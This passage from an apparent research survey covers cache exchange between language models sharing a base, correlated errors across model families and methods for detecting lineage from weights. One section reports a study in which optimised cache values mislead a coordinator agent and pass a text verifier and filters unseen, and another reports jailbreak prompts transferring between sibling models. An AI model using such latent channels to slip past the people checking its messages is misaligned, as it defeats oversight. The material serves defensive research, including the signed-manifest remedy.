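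A second version doesn't require both models to read the same text. Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B each received half of the paragraphs needed for a HotpotQA question, and the translator condensed the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary. The receiver scored an F1 of 35.1 with the summary and 32.7 with a written message of up to 200 tokens. But a receiver that read all the paragraphs scored only 30.0. Rossi and colleagues had trained the translator on HotpotQA questions and left both models unchanged, so part of the gain probably comes from that training.

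If every model can send to every other, *n* models need *n*(*n* − 1) one-way translators. Dery and colleagues avoid this growth with a common cache space, where each model has one map into the space and one out of it. Adding a model requires two new maps and no changes to the existing ones.

| Number of models | Translators for every pair, *n*(*n* − 1) | Maps to and from a common space, 2*n* | Close siblings |
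|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 0 |

The common space is the most standard-like of these designs, but the evidence for it is weak. Dery and colleagues tested it on models with 100 to 400 million parameters. When Lee, Song and colleagues tried it on models with three to four billion, Qwen-3 averaged 36% on three question-answering tests using translated Llama caches, compared with 72% using its own. Llama scored 0% when its own cache was translated into the common space and back. One of the tests has yes-or-no questions, so the model must have failed to produce usable answers. In Dery and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of round trip had improved the models' predictions. Lee, Song and colleagues' version may have been trained badly, so the method still needs a fair test at this size.

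Better translators make ancestry less important to whether two models can communicate. The direct translators that Lee, Song and colleagues built kept 95% of the receivers' accuracy across three unrelated families. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to receivers that have not seen the sender's documents. Ancestry still affects how many translators are needed. Developers add new derivatives to Hugging Face every day, and nobody is going to train a translator for each. If close siblings could use the same translator, 100 models from ten bases would need only 90 translators instead of 9,900. Converting everything through one popular base would reduce the number to 18, but each message between two other lineages would then need two translations. These savings assume that a translator made for one sibling works for the rest.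 That may not hold, since in tests of KVPacket a repair trained on one model's caches often did worse on a sibling's.

### Agent protocols and the Agent Vector Protocol

The established protocols for agents do not cover direct exchange of models' internal states. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents send each other tasks and results. Fu and colleagues describe both as formal protocols for text, in which one model writes a message and another reads it.

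The *Agent Vector Protocol (AVP)*, a proposal from VectorArc, defines a binary format for caches and hidden states, which can be sent inside A2A or MCP messages. Two agents first compare their models' architecture, dimensions, tokenizer and a hash of the weights (a short code that changes if any weight changes). If both run the same model, they exchange caches. If their models differ, they exchange a much smaller vector, which the software converts using the words their vocabularies share. If neither method works, they use text.

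Unlike a shared base, AVP has a written specification, version numbers and a reference program with hundreds of tests. But it has no good way to recognise that two models derive from the same base, because their hashes differ even if their caches are almost interchangeable. When the hashes differ, the April 2026 release of *AVP* checks for matching structure, but unrelated models can match too, as Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 do. A declared base checkpoint, together with the result of a compatibility test, would be more useful than either the hash check or the structure check.

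AVP's results for different models are also unconvincing. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, for versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. "7B" and "3B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | With the converted vector | With a written message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B to Qwen 3B | 82.5% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen 7B to Llama 3B | 76.0% | 77.0% | 86.5% |
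| Llama 3B to Qwen 7B | 91.0% | 90.0% | 82.0% |

In all three cases the receiver did about as well as it did alone, so the vector seems to have carried almost nothing useful. The vector beat the written message only where the message came from a weaker model and made the receiver do worse. With the vector from Llama 3B, Qwen 7B's score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 79.3%, but a model much weaker at programming seems unlikely to have supplied that improvement. Extra computation or a different prompt may explain it better.

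### Sending a cache or computing it again

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. It stores both a key and a value, and each number takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. One token therefore needs

36 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

The cache for 1,000 tokens is about 147 megabytes, while the text is about four kilobytes. A receiver that gets the text has to compute the cache from it, but this is quick. In DroidSpeak's example, an 8-billion-parameter model read 40,000 tokens in 4 seconds, or about 0.1 seconds per 1,000 tokens. The table applies that speed to Qwen3-8B and ignores network delays.

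| Connection | Sending the cache for 1,000 tokens | Sending the text and computing the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 11.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.12 s | 0.1 s |
| 100 gigabits per second | 0.01 s | 0.1 s |

The two methods take equally long at about 12 gigabits per second. The length of the text makes little difference, because both times grow roughly in proportion to it. Storing the cache at 4 bits per number would lower the break-even speed to about 3 gigabits per second, and a faster processor at the receiving end would raise it. So a full cache is worth sending within one machine or between machines in the same data centre, but over the public internet it is nearly always better to send the text.

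The calculation changes if the sender would have to write something new. According to AVP's documentation, a model with 7 billion parameters generates about 22 tokens of text in 0.9 seconds. At that rate a 100-token summary takes around four seconds, and sending a 1,000-token cache at 1 gigabit per second would be faster. This may be why the project's notes in *Agent Vector Protocol (AVP)* rule out only internet links slower than 1 gigabit per second. But a sender that still has the original document could forward it even faster.

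Compression could eventually remove the need for the machines to be near each other. Rossi and colleagues' translator produces a summary about as large as the cache for one token, however long the document is. For Qwen3-0.6B, that is roughly 115 kilobytes, which takes about a millisecond to send at 1 gigabit per second. They tested the translator only with very small models, on questions that need one fact from each side, so a summary of this size may not be enough for a long contract or a large program.

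### Who can use direct exchange

Both sides also need access to the models' internals. The sender has to export its keys and values, and the receiver has to accept keys and values that it did not compute. Ordinary commercial interfaces allow neither, since they take in text, images or similar data and return a finished answer. When a provider caches a long prompt for a customer, the cache stays on the provider's machines. According to AVP's documentation, the software requires self-hosted models and cannot help users of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google interfaces.

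Open weights do not guarantee access to a model's internals either. A company that uses a Qwen derivative through another firm's hosting service usually gets the same text interface as everyone else. In most realistic cases, then, one operator downloads models from several developers and runs them together. For that operator, a shared base works as a standard between the models. Two companies running their own agents in different places would need a fast connection, modified software at both ends and considerable trust.

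A company that shares the cache its agent computed from a document may have to trust the recipient with the document itself, because researchers have partly reconstructed inputs from embeddings and hidden activations. It is safer to treat a cache as a copy of the text unless a particular method has been shown to prevent such reconstruction.

### Altered caches and the limits of text logs

People who supervise a group of agents can read the messages that pass between them, but they can't read a cache in the same way because its individual numbers have no straightforward meaning for a person (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *The Latent Space*). *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, June 2026) tested how an attacker could exploit this.

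Each of several "specialist" agents received a different part of the evidence for a question. Every specialist wrote a short statement and sent its full cache to a coordinator, which gave the final answer. A separate verifier could read the statements and exclude a specialist. All the agents ran the same checkpoint, so their coordinates matched exactly.

Without an attack, the coordinator answered 33.8% of 65 questions correctly with the caches and 23.1% with the statements alone. With so few questions, a difference of this size could be chance, but results were also better with the caches on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, at 45.0% against 24.4%. The comparison favours the caches, since a short statement leaves out most of the evidence. The specialists sent about 279 megabytes per question and saved an estimated 0.6 seconds. This estimate excludes network time because all the agents shared one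 processor. Sending the caches to the coordinator over a connection slower than about 3.5 gigabits per second would eliminate the saving.

Brito and Baquero then tampered with one specialist per question. They left its statement and cached evidence alone and changed only the entries for a few extra, wordless steps that the specialist computes after reading.

| Change to one specialist's entries | Correct answers |
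|---|---|
| None | 32.3% |
| Random numbers | 0% |
| All values multiplied by 8 | 0% |
| Values optimised to mislead the coordinator, at normal size | 7.7% |

A filter for unusually large values helped against the crude attacks but rejected none of the optimised caches. The attacker needs the coordinator's weights to optimise the values, and those weights are already public if the coordinator runs an unmodified open base model.

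In these cases, the only visible problem in a complete log of the agents' text would be the bad final answer, since the statements would look reasonable and the verifier would have approved them. Text logs are also incomplete without an attack. In one analysis with no tampering, the coordinator gave 21 correct answers with the caches, and for ten of them there was a specialist whose removal made the answer wrong. An investigator who read only the short statements could not reliably tell what that specialist had contributed.

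Brito and Baquero's remedy is a signed manifest. The sender computes a code from the cache, its statement, the model's identity and a secret key, and the receiver checks the code before using the cache. The check accepted all 774 untouched caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Once the coordinator discarded the rejected caches, its accuracy returned to 33.8%. But the check verifies only who sent a cache and that nobody changed it on the way, so a compromised specialist can still send a harmful cache of its own with a valid manifest.

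Auditors need a record that links each cache to the text it was computed from. At 279 megabytes per question, storing the caches for 1,000 questions a day would take about 100 terabytes a year. It would be much cheaper to store the text each agent read and a hash of its checkpoint, then recompute the cache when an auditor needs to check it. The auditor would have to accept an approximate match, because different processors round numbers differently. The auditor would also need the sender's exact weights, which are available for a public base. But a company may keep its own derivative private, and the base's weights would then give only a rough idea of what the cache should have contained.

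## Shared bases and correlated failures across the ecosystem

Derivatives of one base may inherit its mistakes along with its internal coordinates. Many products could then fail on the same input, and one would be a poor check on another. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a general form of this problem, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, when two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the overall quality of hiring can fall even if the algorithm makes each individual decision more accurate, because both firms lose a good candidate whom it underrates.

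In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the term "algorithmic monoculture" to systems that share only some components, such as training data or a base model. They proposed that shared components make outcome homogenization more common. This is when the same people get a bad result from every system they encounter, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. For base models, the reasoning is that pretraining causes some of a model's mistakes, fine-tuning corrects only part of them, and the rest appear in every derivative.

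### Two models that each fail on 20% of cases

If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong about a case is

*P*(both wrong) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two models each fail on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.2² = 4% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenization as the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected from independent errors, which here is 12/4 = 3.

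| Error correlation | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Second model right when the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 3.2% | 8% |

Suppose a company uses the second model to check the first. When the first model is wrong, the checker is right 80% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 40% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even though its overall accuracy is still 80%. On yes-or-no questions, the two models agree in 84% of cases at that correlation, and about one in seven of those agreed answers is wrong, compared with about one in 17 if their errors were independent.

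Correlation does have one benefit for the company. The models disagree half as often, so staff have fewer cases to resolve.

Larger panels run into the same limit. If *N* estimates have equal variance and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as that of

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this to rough numerical estimates. Errors from different small models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 such estimates were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Repeated estimates from a single model had a correlation of 0.906, which by the same formula makes 30 of them worth 1.1. Using different models helped, but far less than their number suggests.

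### How often different models make the same mistake

Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong but choose different answers, and that disagreement would alert the company to a problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two wrong models gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

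At the HELM rate, the company's checker would agree with a wrong answer in 12% × 0.6 = 7.2% of all cases. If errors were independent and wrong choices were random, the figure would be 1.3%.

Accuracy strongly predicted how often two models agreed on their errors. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 14 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, having the same developer added 6.6, and having the same architecture added 7.6.

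The architecture result doesn't measure the effect of a common base, because Kim and colleagues identified architecture by the name of the software class that loads a model. The class for Llama also loads Falcon3 and an older DeepSeek model, neither of which derives from Llama's weights. A more informative pair on HELM is a Llama 3.2 vision model and the Llama 3.1 text model on which it appears to be based, which gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

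Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two models with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.5 agree on 84% of yes-or-no questions. Independent models of the same accuracy would agree on 68%, so *κ* = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

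Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers, which should exclude most comparisons between closely related models. Similarity still rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on hard questions than on easy ones, so the rise doesn't seem to be explained by accurate models failing mainly on the hardest questions.

They also tested nine models as judges of other models' written answers. Even with accuracy controlled for, judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, rated 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. The two Qwen models differ in size, so the bias doesn't seem to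 require a common base.

### High similarity without a common base

Some of the highest error correlations are between proprietary models from competing companies. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash estimated 34 regression coefficients, which describe how strongly each variable affects an outcome. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Part of this correlation came from confusing a variable's overall association with its effect when the other variables stay fixed. Removing that component lowered the correlation on the real datasets whose variables overlap.

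*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures are weaker evidence of correlated failures than they look, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have an error correlation of 0.86.

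In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and used an embedding model to compare the meaning of the responses. Average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suggest shared data or training text written by other models as possible explanations.

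Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that responses to the same request receive high similarity scores even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Neither study collected human responses, so nobody knows whether people given the same request would vary much more.

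### What a common base adds

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of models with and without a common base. They started with 75 small base models, produced by three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around its safety training, and correlated the results.

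| What the two models share | Correlation of failures |
|---|---|
| The same base checkpoint | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.173, while sharing data raised it by only 0.032. The base model had the larger effect in all 25 datasets. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run from the same random seed on different hardware. The new models were barely more similar to the original than any other model trained on that data. The trained weights therefore matter much more than the random starting weights, as Tang and colleagues also found for subliminal learning in Pythia.

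Even so, models with neither a common base nor common data had a correlation of 0.779. Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and every model had the same architecture and safety training. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of each request and each way of disguising it, the extra correlation associated with a common base grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on the prompts for which they could do this. Raw correlations can therefore understate how much more models with a common base resemble each other in their particular mistakes than unrelated models do.

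The difference was smaller in a study of models that judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from Qwen2.5-7B with the same method but different seeds. The average correlation between different models was 0.24. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, both would be wrong together about 10% of the time for the Qwen pair and 8% for different models, compared with 4% if errors were independent. Replacing one of the Qwen judges with an unrelated model would therefore remove only about a third of the excess joint failures. This result comes from a single pair, but it suggests that using different base models isn't enough to make a panel's errors independent.

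How similar siblings are also depends on the task. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined five fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between siblings' right and wrong answers was 0.94 on the knowledge test MMLU but only 0.40 on the mathematics test GSM8K. Fine-tuning may leave most factual knowledge unchanged while changing how a model works through a problem. Long written solutions also give two similar models more chances to diverge.

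### Predicting a model's score from its relatives

If derivatives inherit strengths and weaknesses, a model's relatives should help predict its scores. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano et al., 2025) tested this on 2,934 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Its simplest method predicts a model's result on each question by averaging the results of its parents, children and other close relatives. On 200 test models, these predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.523. The correlation was 0.256 for a neural network that used architecture, size and model type instead of family links.

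Their better method gives every model *u* a short vector *m*<sub>u</sub> and every question *i* a vector *x*<sub>i</sub>. The predicted chance of a correct answer is *σ*(*m*<sub>u</sub> · *x*<sub>i</sub>), where *σ* converts any number into a probability. While fitting the vectors, it adds a penalty of

½ Σ<sub>u,v</sub> *A*<sub>uv</sub> |*m*<sub>u</sub> − *m*<sub>v</sub>|²

where *A*<sub>uv</sub> is 1 if one model derives from the other and 0 if not. The penalty keeps parents and children close together unless their answers give a reason to separate them. The method also links similar questions. It raised the correlation to 0.579 for the whole leaderboard, and reached 0.719 within a group of Qwen2.5-7B derivatives.

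Tamura and colleagues conclude that derivatives inherit specialised knowledge and complex reasoning more directly than the ability to follow instructions. Among the Qwen derivatives, simple averaging predicted scores on a multi-step reasoning test with a correlation of 0.612, compared with only 0.175 on an instruction-following test. But that comparison used just 18 test models, and with 200 models from the whole leaderboard, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.379 and 0.373. There is good evidence that lineage helps predict scores in general, but not that it predicts one of these skills better than the other. Related models with similar scores may also still fail on different questions.

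### Separating weights from data, teachers and accuracy

Shared weights clearly make sibling models more similar, but much of the similarity between models in general has other sources. In the study by Chang and colleagues, changing the pretraining data made little difference when models were trained in separate runs. Data could still be a cause elsewhere, since large collections of web text overlap and commercial developers may also use similar material for later training. None of these studies isolates the effect of distillation from a common teacher. Accuracy predicts similarity, but it may partly be a proxy for newer data, more training or better teachers.

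Errors in a test's answer key can also add to the measured similarity between models, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. In the study of numerical estimates, 5.5% of the questions had suspect answers, but removing those questions changed the average errors only slightly.

DeepSeek's distilled models would allow a useful first test of whether similar errors come from a shared base or a shared teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has the same base as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct but not the same teacher. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B has a different base but was trained with the same teacher. If the distilled Qwen model's errors were closer to the Alibaba model's than to the Llama model's, that would point to the base, while the opposite result would point to the teacher. However, Qwen and Llama had different pretraining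 data, so the test could not separate the effect of the base's weights from the effect of the data used to train them.

A clean test would need several pretraining runs on the same data, as Chang and colleagues had, and several kinds of fine-tuning on each resulting base. Researchers would have to vary the fine-tuning data and the teacher separately, compare models of similar accuracy, and remove the general difficulty of each question before correlating the errors. Chang and colleagues met several of these conditions, but their siblings differed only in the order of the safety examples. When they repeated the experiment with other safety data, the advantage for a common base was almost the same (0.178, compared with 0.175 originally). They still compared models that shared the same safety data, whereas derivatives from two companies would normally differ much more.

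### Weaknesses inherited from a base

Models can have different weak points even after safety training. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against one model was also the best against its sibling 67% of the time, compared with 27% for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Someone who finds a weakness in a public base or one of its derivatives may therefore have a good idea of its siblings' weaknesses, even if those models are private.

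Sharing a base mostly affects which particular prompts work, so separate bases offer limited protection against someone who tries many prompts. The 10% of prompts that worked best against one model succeeded 99% as often against a sibling built on the same base, 93% as often against a model from another run on the same data, and 92% as often when the data differed too.

The overall failure rate depended more on other choices. Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the individual pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. Two siblings can therefore have very similar weak points but fail at different rates.

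A weakness specific to one checkpoint would spread to models derived from it, not to every model with the same brand name. Qwen derivatives are built on many different bases, so a flaw in one base would normally affect a minority of them. A flaw in data that Alibaba used for every model size could affect many more.

### The case for a common base

Developers who share a base can share the work of testing it. If an auditor finds a flaw in a popular base, the makers of all its derivatives know what to look for, and many probes trained on a base also work on its derivatives. Repairs are harder to share, because changing the base doesn't change copies that people have already fine-tuned. Developers could retrain their derivatives, or try adding the difference between the repaired and original base weights to the derivatives' weights. The second method uses the same arithmetic as merging and can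 fail in the same ways.

Fine-tuning can restore some diversity, judging by the correlation of 0.40 on mathematics. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares models' preferences among 15 outcomes. The correlation was 0.05 between Llama 3.1-70B and a Hermes model built on the same base weights, compared with 0.60 between Llama and DeepSeek. But Hermes gave a usable answer to 37.1% of the questions, and its results did not correlate strongly with any other model's, so unreliable measurement could explain much of the difference.

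Bommasani and colleagues also got mixed results when they adapted shared base models to several tasks. With face images, models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures, perhaps because they had all learned the quirks of one small dataset. With text, training only a new final layer produced more homogeneous failures than full fine-tuning, but changing less than 0.1% of the base's weights brought homogenization down to about the level of full fine-tuning. The share of weights two models have in common is therefore a poor measure of how similar their failures will be.

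Diversity also has a drawback if it means using a worse model. In the earlier example, the company could replace its checker with an unrelated model that is wrong 40% of the time, independently of the first model's errors. The new checker would be right in 60% of the cases where the first model is wrong, compared with 40% for the current checker. But on yes-or-no questions, the two models would disagree in 44% of all cases instead of 16%, and most of those disagreements would be false alarms.

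Economic studies of hiring also find that sharing a model has mixed effects. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, compared with 0.3% when applicants were ranked at random. But when each firm could hire only one person, sharing a model matched successful applicants with employers they liked better, because those applicants had more offers to choose from. Firms did best with the newest models from different companies, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

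*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can do better than separate ones. In its simulations, results were best when all firms used the average of many independent estimates, slightly worse when they used separate estimates, and clearly worse when they shared a single estimate. A shared panel of models with different bases could gain some of the benefit of averaging, but a single popular base is closer to the single shared estimate.

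## Establishing which systems share a base and can exchange internal states

Anyone who wants two agents to exchange caches, or to avoid making the same mistakes, needs to know whether their models share a base. Most people would start with what the developers declare. Several tests can check such a declaration against the models themselves, but a separate test is needed to show whether one model can use another's cache.

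### What developers declare

On Hugging Face, the "base_model" field and the label for the relation, such as "finetune" or "quantized", are optional, and the platform doesn't verify them. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, analysed all 2,751,212 model repositories on the Hub in March 2026 and found usable information about the base in only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth of models, 54.3% had none. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a base-model tag on 29.6% of 1.9 million models. Few of the untagged models are likely to be original bases, since Lan and colleagues put fine-tuned models at 99.6% of the total.

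The text of a model card sometimes identifies the parent when the metadata doesn't. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 derivatives whose cards no longer had the metadata field. A simple program listed the model names in the rest of each card, and the first name was the right parent 54% of the time. Most of these uploaders had declared a parent, so the cards of untagged models are probably less helpful. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reported an older survey in which about 60% of models had no card or one without useful information about the parent. Many of the other cards named only the original base, not the models in between.

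Some entries are missing, wrong or misleading. In a March 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face metadata, the base-model field was empty for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although the model's name indicates its base. CogView4-6B, an image generator, was listed as a fine-tune of GLM-4-9B, a larger language model that it probably uses only to process prompts. Lan and colleagues note that users also copy metadata from other repositories.

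Software that compiles this information can't supply what uploaders left out. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated standard inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The inventories had all the required structural fields but lacked many of the details that should come from model cards.

### What licences and laws require

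Most Qwen and DeepSeek models have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Anyone who redistributes their weights must keep the licence and copyright notices, but doesn't have to name the base in the new model's name or on its card. The notices don't reliably identify the base either, since *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found no licence file for 93.4% of the 6,664 models it checked.

Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, from 2024, requires developers who distribute a derivative to display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name. The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so a name that begins with "Llama" doesn't prove that a model contains Llama's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B does contain them, even though its name begins with "DeepSeek".

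The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so a company that continued full training of one of them would need about 12 trillion more to reach that threshold, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

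A model's lineage can also determine whether a government may buy it. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe an October 2026 order by the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. They find it unclear how the order applies to models fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their outputs. A supplier could compare weights to show that a model contains no DeepSeek weights, but this would not rule out DeepSeek outputs in its training data.

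### Bases that came to light after release

HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released HUMAIN M3 in September 2026. According to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese news article, the company first presented it as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that it was the same size as MiniMax M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Both models have 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced the model, then confirmed that it was built on MiniMax M3. HUMAIN's press release (2026), dated 3 September, names MiniMax as the developer in its headline.

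The companies' own account is good evidence that one model descends from the other, but it doesn't show that the two can still exchange caches. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026) reports that the new model was trained on more than a trillion further tokens of Arabic material, far more than in typical fine-tuning. That much training could have greatly changed the model's internal representations.

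The evidence for which base Rakuten AI 3.0 uses is weaker. The Japanese company Rakuten launched the model on 17 March 2026 as part of a government-backed programme and described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Huxiu reports that within hours, developers found a DeepSeek model type in its configuration file. This entry establishes the architecture but not where the weights came from. A statement from Rakuten or a comparison of the model's weights with DeepSeek's would be stronger evidence.

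Huxiu also lists Composer 2, from the American coding-tool company Cursor, as a derivative of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The article wrongly places Cursor in Europe, so its claim is best treated as a lead to verify. Cursor has offered Composer 2 as a service without releasing the weights, so outsiders have to rely on company statements and tests of its outputs.

### Comparing weights

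If both models are public, a tester can compare their weights position by position. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that samples the same positions in every model of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

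The tool also compares three other properties: how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, the small vectors used for normalisation, and each matrix's largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along its main directions. A fitted formula converts all four properties into a probability of shared ancestry. The tool reports a match at 0.9 or above and treats anything from 0.5 up to 0.9 as inconclusive.

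In July 2025, an anonymous group publicly reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in how the spread of their weights varies from layer to layer. Unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7, so the result was suspicious, but Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

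Sampled weights can even reveal the recipe of a merge. Let *y* be the merged model's sample, *x*<sub>0</sub> that of the common base and *x*<sub>i</sub> those of the candidate parents. Least squares finds the shares *β*<sub>i</sub> that best satisfy

*y* − *x*<sub>0</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> *β*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)

Monarch-7B's maker published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for the model's three parents, and the method estimated them at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. If a true parent is missing from the list of candidates, the method may assign its share to more distant ancestors.

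Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder its neurons, which changes no outputs but defeats a position-by-position comparison. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around this by multiplying the matrices that lead into and out of each block's neurons:

*M* = *W*<sub>out</sub>*W*<sub>in</sub>

In the earlier example with two neurons, this product is (6, 2) for both the original network and its reordered twin, because the reordering cancels out. In real models *M* is a square matrix, and training gives it a similar pattern along the diagonal even in unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract that part:

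*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)*I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* is the width of the matrix and *I* is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the cosine between the two models' *R* matrices, averaged over the layers. Two models count as related if their score is higher than the reference model's highest score with a set of unrelated models.

This score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this with a third model from the same lineage, which they call a witness. For models *A* and *B* and witness *W*, they calculate

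*C*(*A*; *B*, *W*) = cos(*θ*<sub>B</sub> − *θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>W</sub> − *θ*<sub>A</sub>)

where *θ* stands for a model's weights. Suppose a parent has the weights (0, 0) and its two children have (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the children are at right angles, so the cosine is 0. From the first child, the parent lies in the direction (−1, 0) and the sibling in the direction (−1, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.71. The method picks the model with the lower value as the parent.

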